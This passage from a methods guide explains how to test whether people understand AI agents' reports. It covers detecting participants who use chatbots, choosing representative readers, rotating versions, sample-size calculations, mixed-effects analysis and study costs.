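**Keystroke records** show when someone pastes an answer. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. Their method would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. It also wasn't meant to catch someone who used a chatbot only to understand a question. This second gap is the most serious for a comprehension test, because a reader who had a chatbot explain the text would still type the paraphrase themselves.

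Keystroke records are also of little use for checking multiple-choice answers, and Westwood's program imitated human typing, including corrections. Testers can't rely on timing either. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were not significantly faster than the others, and their median time was longer. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspect that programs produced some of the reaction times in an experiment with 39 people on Prolific. Their only evidence is that the times resembled simulated ones.

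**Showing the text as an image** prevents copying. In the 2023 study on Prolific, this reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 21.5%, and to 15.9% when the researchers also asked people directly not to use AI. Chatbots can now read screenshots, so the effect is probably smaller. An image also excludes people who use screen readers and makes it harder to look up words in a dictionary, which unaided readers are allowed to do.

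Testers should ask participants not to use AI because asking is easy, even though it may not help. Xu and Malkin detected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it and by four of the 50 they didn't ask, but that difference could easily be chance. The website's payment system is a poor deterrent. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, workers were paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions visibly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises to compensate researchers for automated respondents that its checks detect, but not for people who consult a chatbot.

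Blocking paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Mercer (2026) concludes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that no single method reliably solves the problem of bogus respondents.

A tester who can't supervise everyone can supervise a random fifth of the readers and compare their scores with everyone else's. If the unsupervised readers do much better, AI help is a likely reason, although nerves could also lower the supervised readers' scores.

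### Whose understanding counts?

The same text can pass with one group of readers and fail with another. Here are invented results for the agent's message about the gate and the clearer rewrite, with 20 readers in each cell:

| Readers | Correct paraphrases of the original | Correct paraphrases of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on the project | 18 | 19 |
| Engineers new to the project | 0 | 17 |
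| General public | 0 | 8 |

A developer who tested only the project's engineers would conclude that the rewrite was barely worth doing. Newcomers know what a build is but need the rewrite to explain the gate. Many members of the public may fail because they don't know what a build is. If the public will never receive the message, their failures are no reason to change it, and explaining builds would waste the engineers' time.

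The readers in a study should resemble the people who will receive the text. Suh and colleagues found that many papers tested students even when the explanations were meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Others used only two or three experts, who may also have helped build the system. People who helped design an agent are likewise poor test readers for its reports.

Testers need a definition of "newcomer" that they can check, such as someone who writes software for a living but has never worked on the project. People may say they qualify just to get paid, so asking them isn't enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes video interviews with survey participants whose answers had looked automated. The interviewers concluded that these were people abroad who knew little English. In a reading test,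 their mistakes would make the text seem harder to understand than it is.

A study can also easily run out of newcomers, because someone who has read one clear report about the project already knows what the gate is when the next report arrives.

### Rotating the versions

Each reader should see only one report on a given job, since a first would help them to understand a second, but should still read some reports from each model. Rotating the versions achieves both:

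| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 reads** | A's report | B's report | A's report | B's report |
| **Group 2 reads** | B's report | A's report | B's report | A's report |

The tester assigns people to groups at random and shuffles the order of the jobs so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same report. The jobs should come from different projects. Otherwise, readers who learn what a label means from one report will find the next report easier.

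### How many answers?

Small differences take a lot of readers to detect. Suppose that unaided readers correctly paraphrase 70% of model A's reports and 80% of model B's. If every answer comes from a different reader, the number of answers needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.8. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models were equally clear, the study would wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 answers per model.

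It is cheaper to have each reader answer on several texts, but those answers are not independent, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If each reader answers on m texts and any two of their answers have a correlation of r, the tester multiplies the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × r

If each reader gives one answer for each of five texts, and answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.3, the study needs 2.2 times as many answers as it would if all answers were independent. That comes to about 640 answers, or 128 readers, per model. These figures assume that each reader sees only one model's reports.

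| Correct paraphrases, A and B | Independent answers per model | Answers with five per reader | Readers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 2,740 | 550 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 640 | 128 |
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 130 | 26 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of readers it needs. Giving each reader more texts reduces that number less than one might expect. With ten texts each instead of five, the study in the middle row would still need 107 readers per model.

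Rotation, where the same people read both models' reports, reduces the number of readers needed far more. A careful reader raises both models' scores, so differences between readers largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, about 85 readers in total would be enough, instead of 256.

AI help also increases the number of answers a study needs. In the earlier example, where it narrowed the gap to 76% versus 83%, the study would need about 520 independent answers per model instead of 290.

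A study can easily miss a small effect. Arvan and Parde, for example, calculated that their repeat of the paraphrase experiment had only a 65% chance of detecting a small difference between the systems.

A tester should also recruit extra people, because some will not pay attention. In one 2026 study, *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, 69 of 509 participants failed a check that asked them to type a highlighted word exactly as shown. At that rate, a tester would need about 300 recruits to get 256 usable readers. The tester should exclude people only for failing a separate check like this one, and should set that rule in advance. Excluding people for nonsensical paraphrases would make the worse text look better, since even an attentive reader may write nonsense about a baffling text.

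### Texts are a sample too

A developer wants to know how well people will understand a model's future reports, not just the five in the study. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about his own field in 1973, arguing that researchers who tested a few words or sentences on many people often treated their results as if they applied to the whole language. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

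Suppose model B's reports are on average 10 percentage points clearer than model A's, with a standard deviation of 15 points across jobs. With only five jobs, the margin of error from the choice of jobs alone would be about 19 points either way. Adding readers would not reduce this margin, but using 50 jobs would reduce it to about 4 points.

The tester should therefore spread the answers over many texts. With 64 jobs, 128 readers per model can still read five reports each, giving ten answers per report. Even then, variation between jobs would lower the power from 80% to about 70%, so the study would need more jobs or more readers to get back to 80%.

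A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account in one analysis. It extends the idea behind the Rasch model, which separated the skill of the readers from the difficulty of the German texts. If p is the probability of a correct paraphrase, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + model effect + reader adjustment + job adjustment + job-by-model adjustment

The developer wants to know the *model effect*, which is the difference between the two language models. It is a "fixed" effect because the study is about these two specific models. The adjustments for readers and jobs are "random" effects because the readers and jobs are samples from larger groups. The analysis estimates how much each kind of adjustment varies and widens the margin of error for the model effect accordingly.

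The last adjustment allows model B's advantage to be larger on some jobs than on others. Without it, a result that depends on a few jobs that happened to favor model B can look certain. But a study with five jobs has too few to show how much the advantage varies, even if the analysis includes this adjustment.

### What would it cost?

Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour, and Arvan and Parde paid about the same, at £12. If a session with five reports lasts 20 minutes, paying 300 recruits $15 an hour would cost $1,500. The 256 usable readers would produce 1,280 paraphrases. Paying two people at the same rate to each spend a minute marking every paraphrase would add about $640, for a total of roughly $2,140 before the website's fees.

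An AI judge is far cheaper than human readers. Thubron's *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls* reports that Westwood's program could complete a survey for about 5 cents. If a judge costs the same per report, scoring all 128 reports (two for each of the 64 jobs) would cost $6.40. This saving makes it worth using a judge's scores to reduce the number of human readers, provided the scores follow people's results closely enough.

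Fifteen dollars an hour won't attract many engineers. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 300 recruits would cost $10,000. Rotation matters most for engineers because it would reduce the number needed to 85, at a cost of about $2,800.

The money saved by rotation can also pay for supervision. With 85 ordinary readers at $15 an hour, a supervisor for each session at an assumed $30 an hour, and the same marking, the total is about $1,500. This excludes travel and missed appointments, but it is less than the cost of the larger, unsupervised study.
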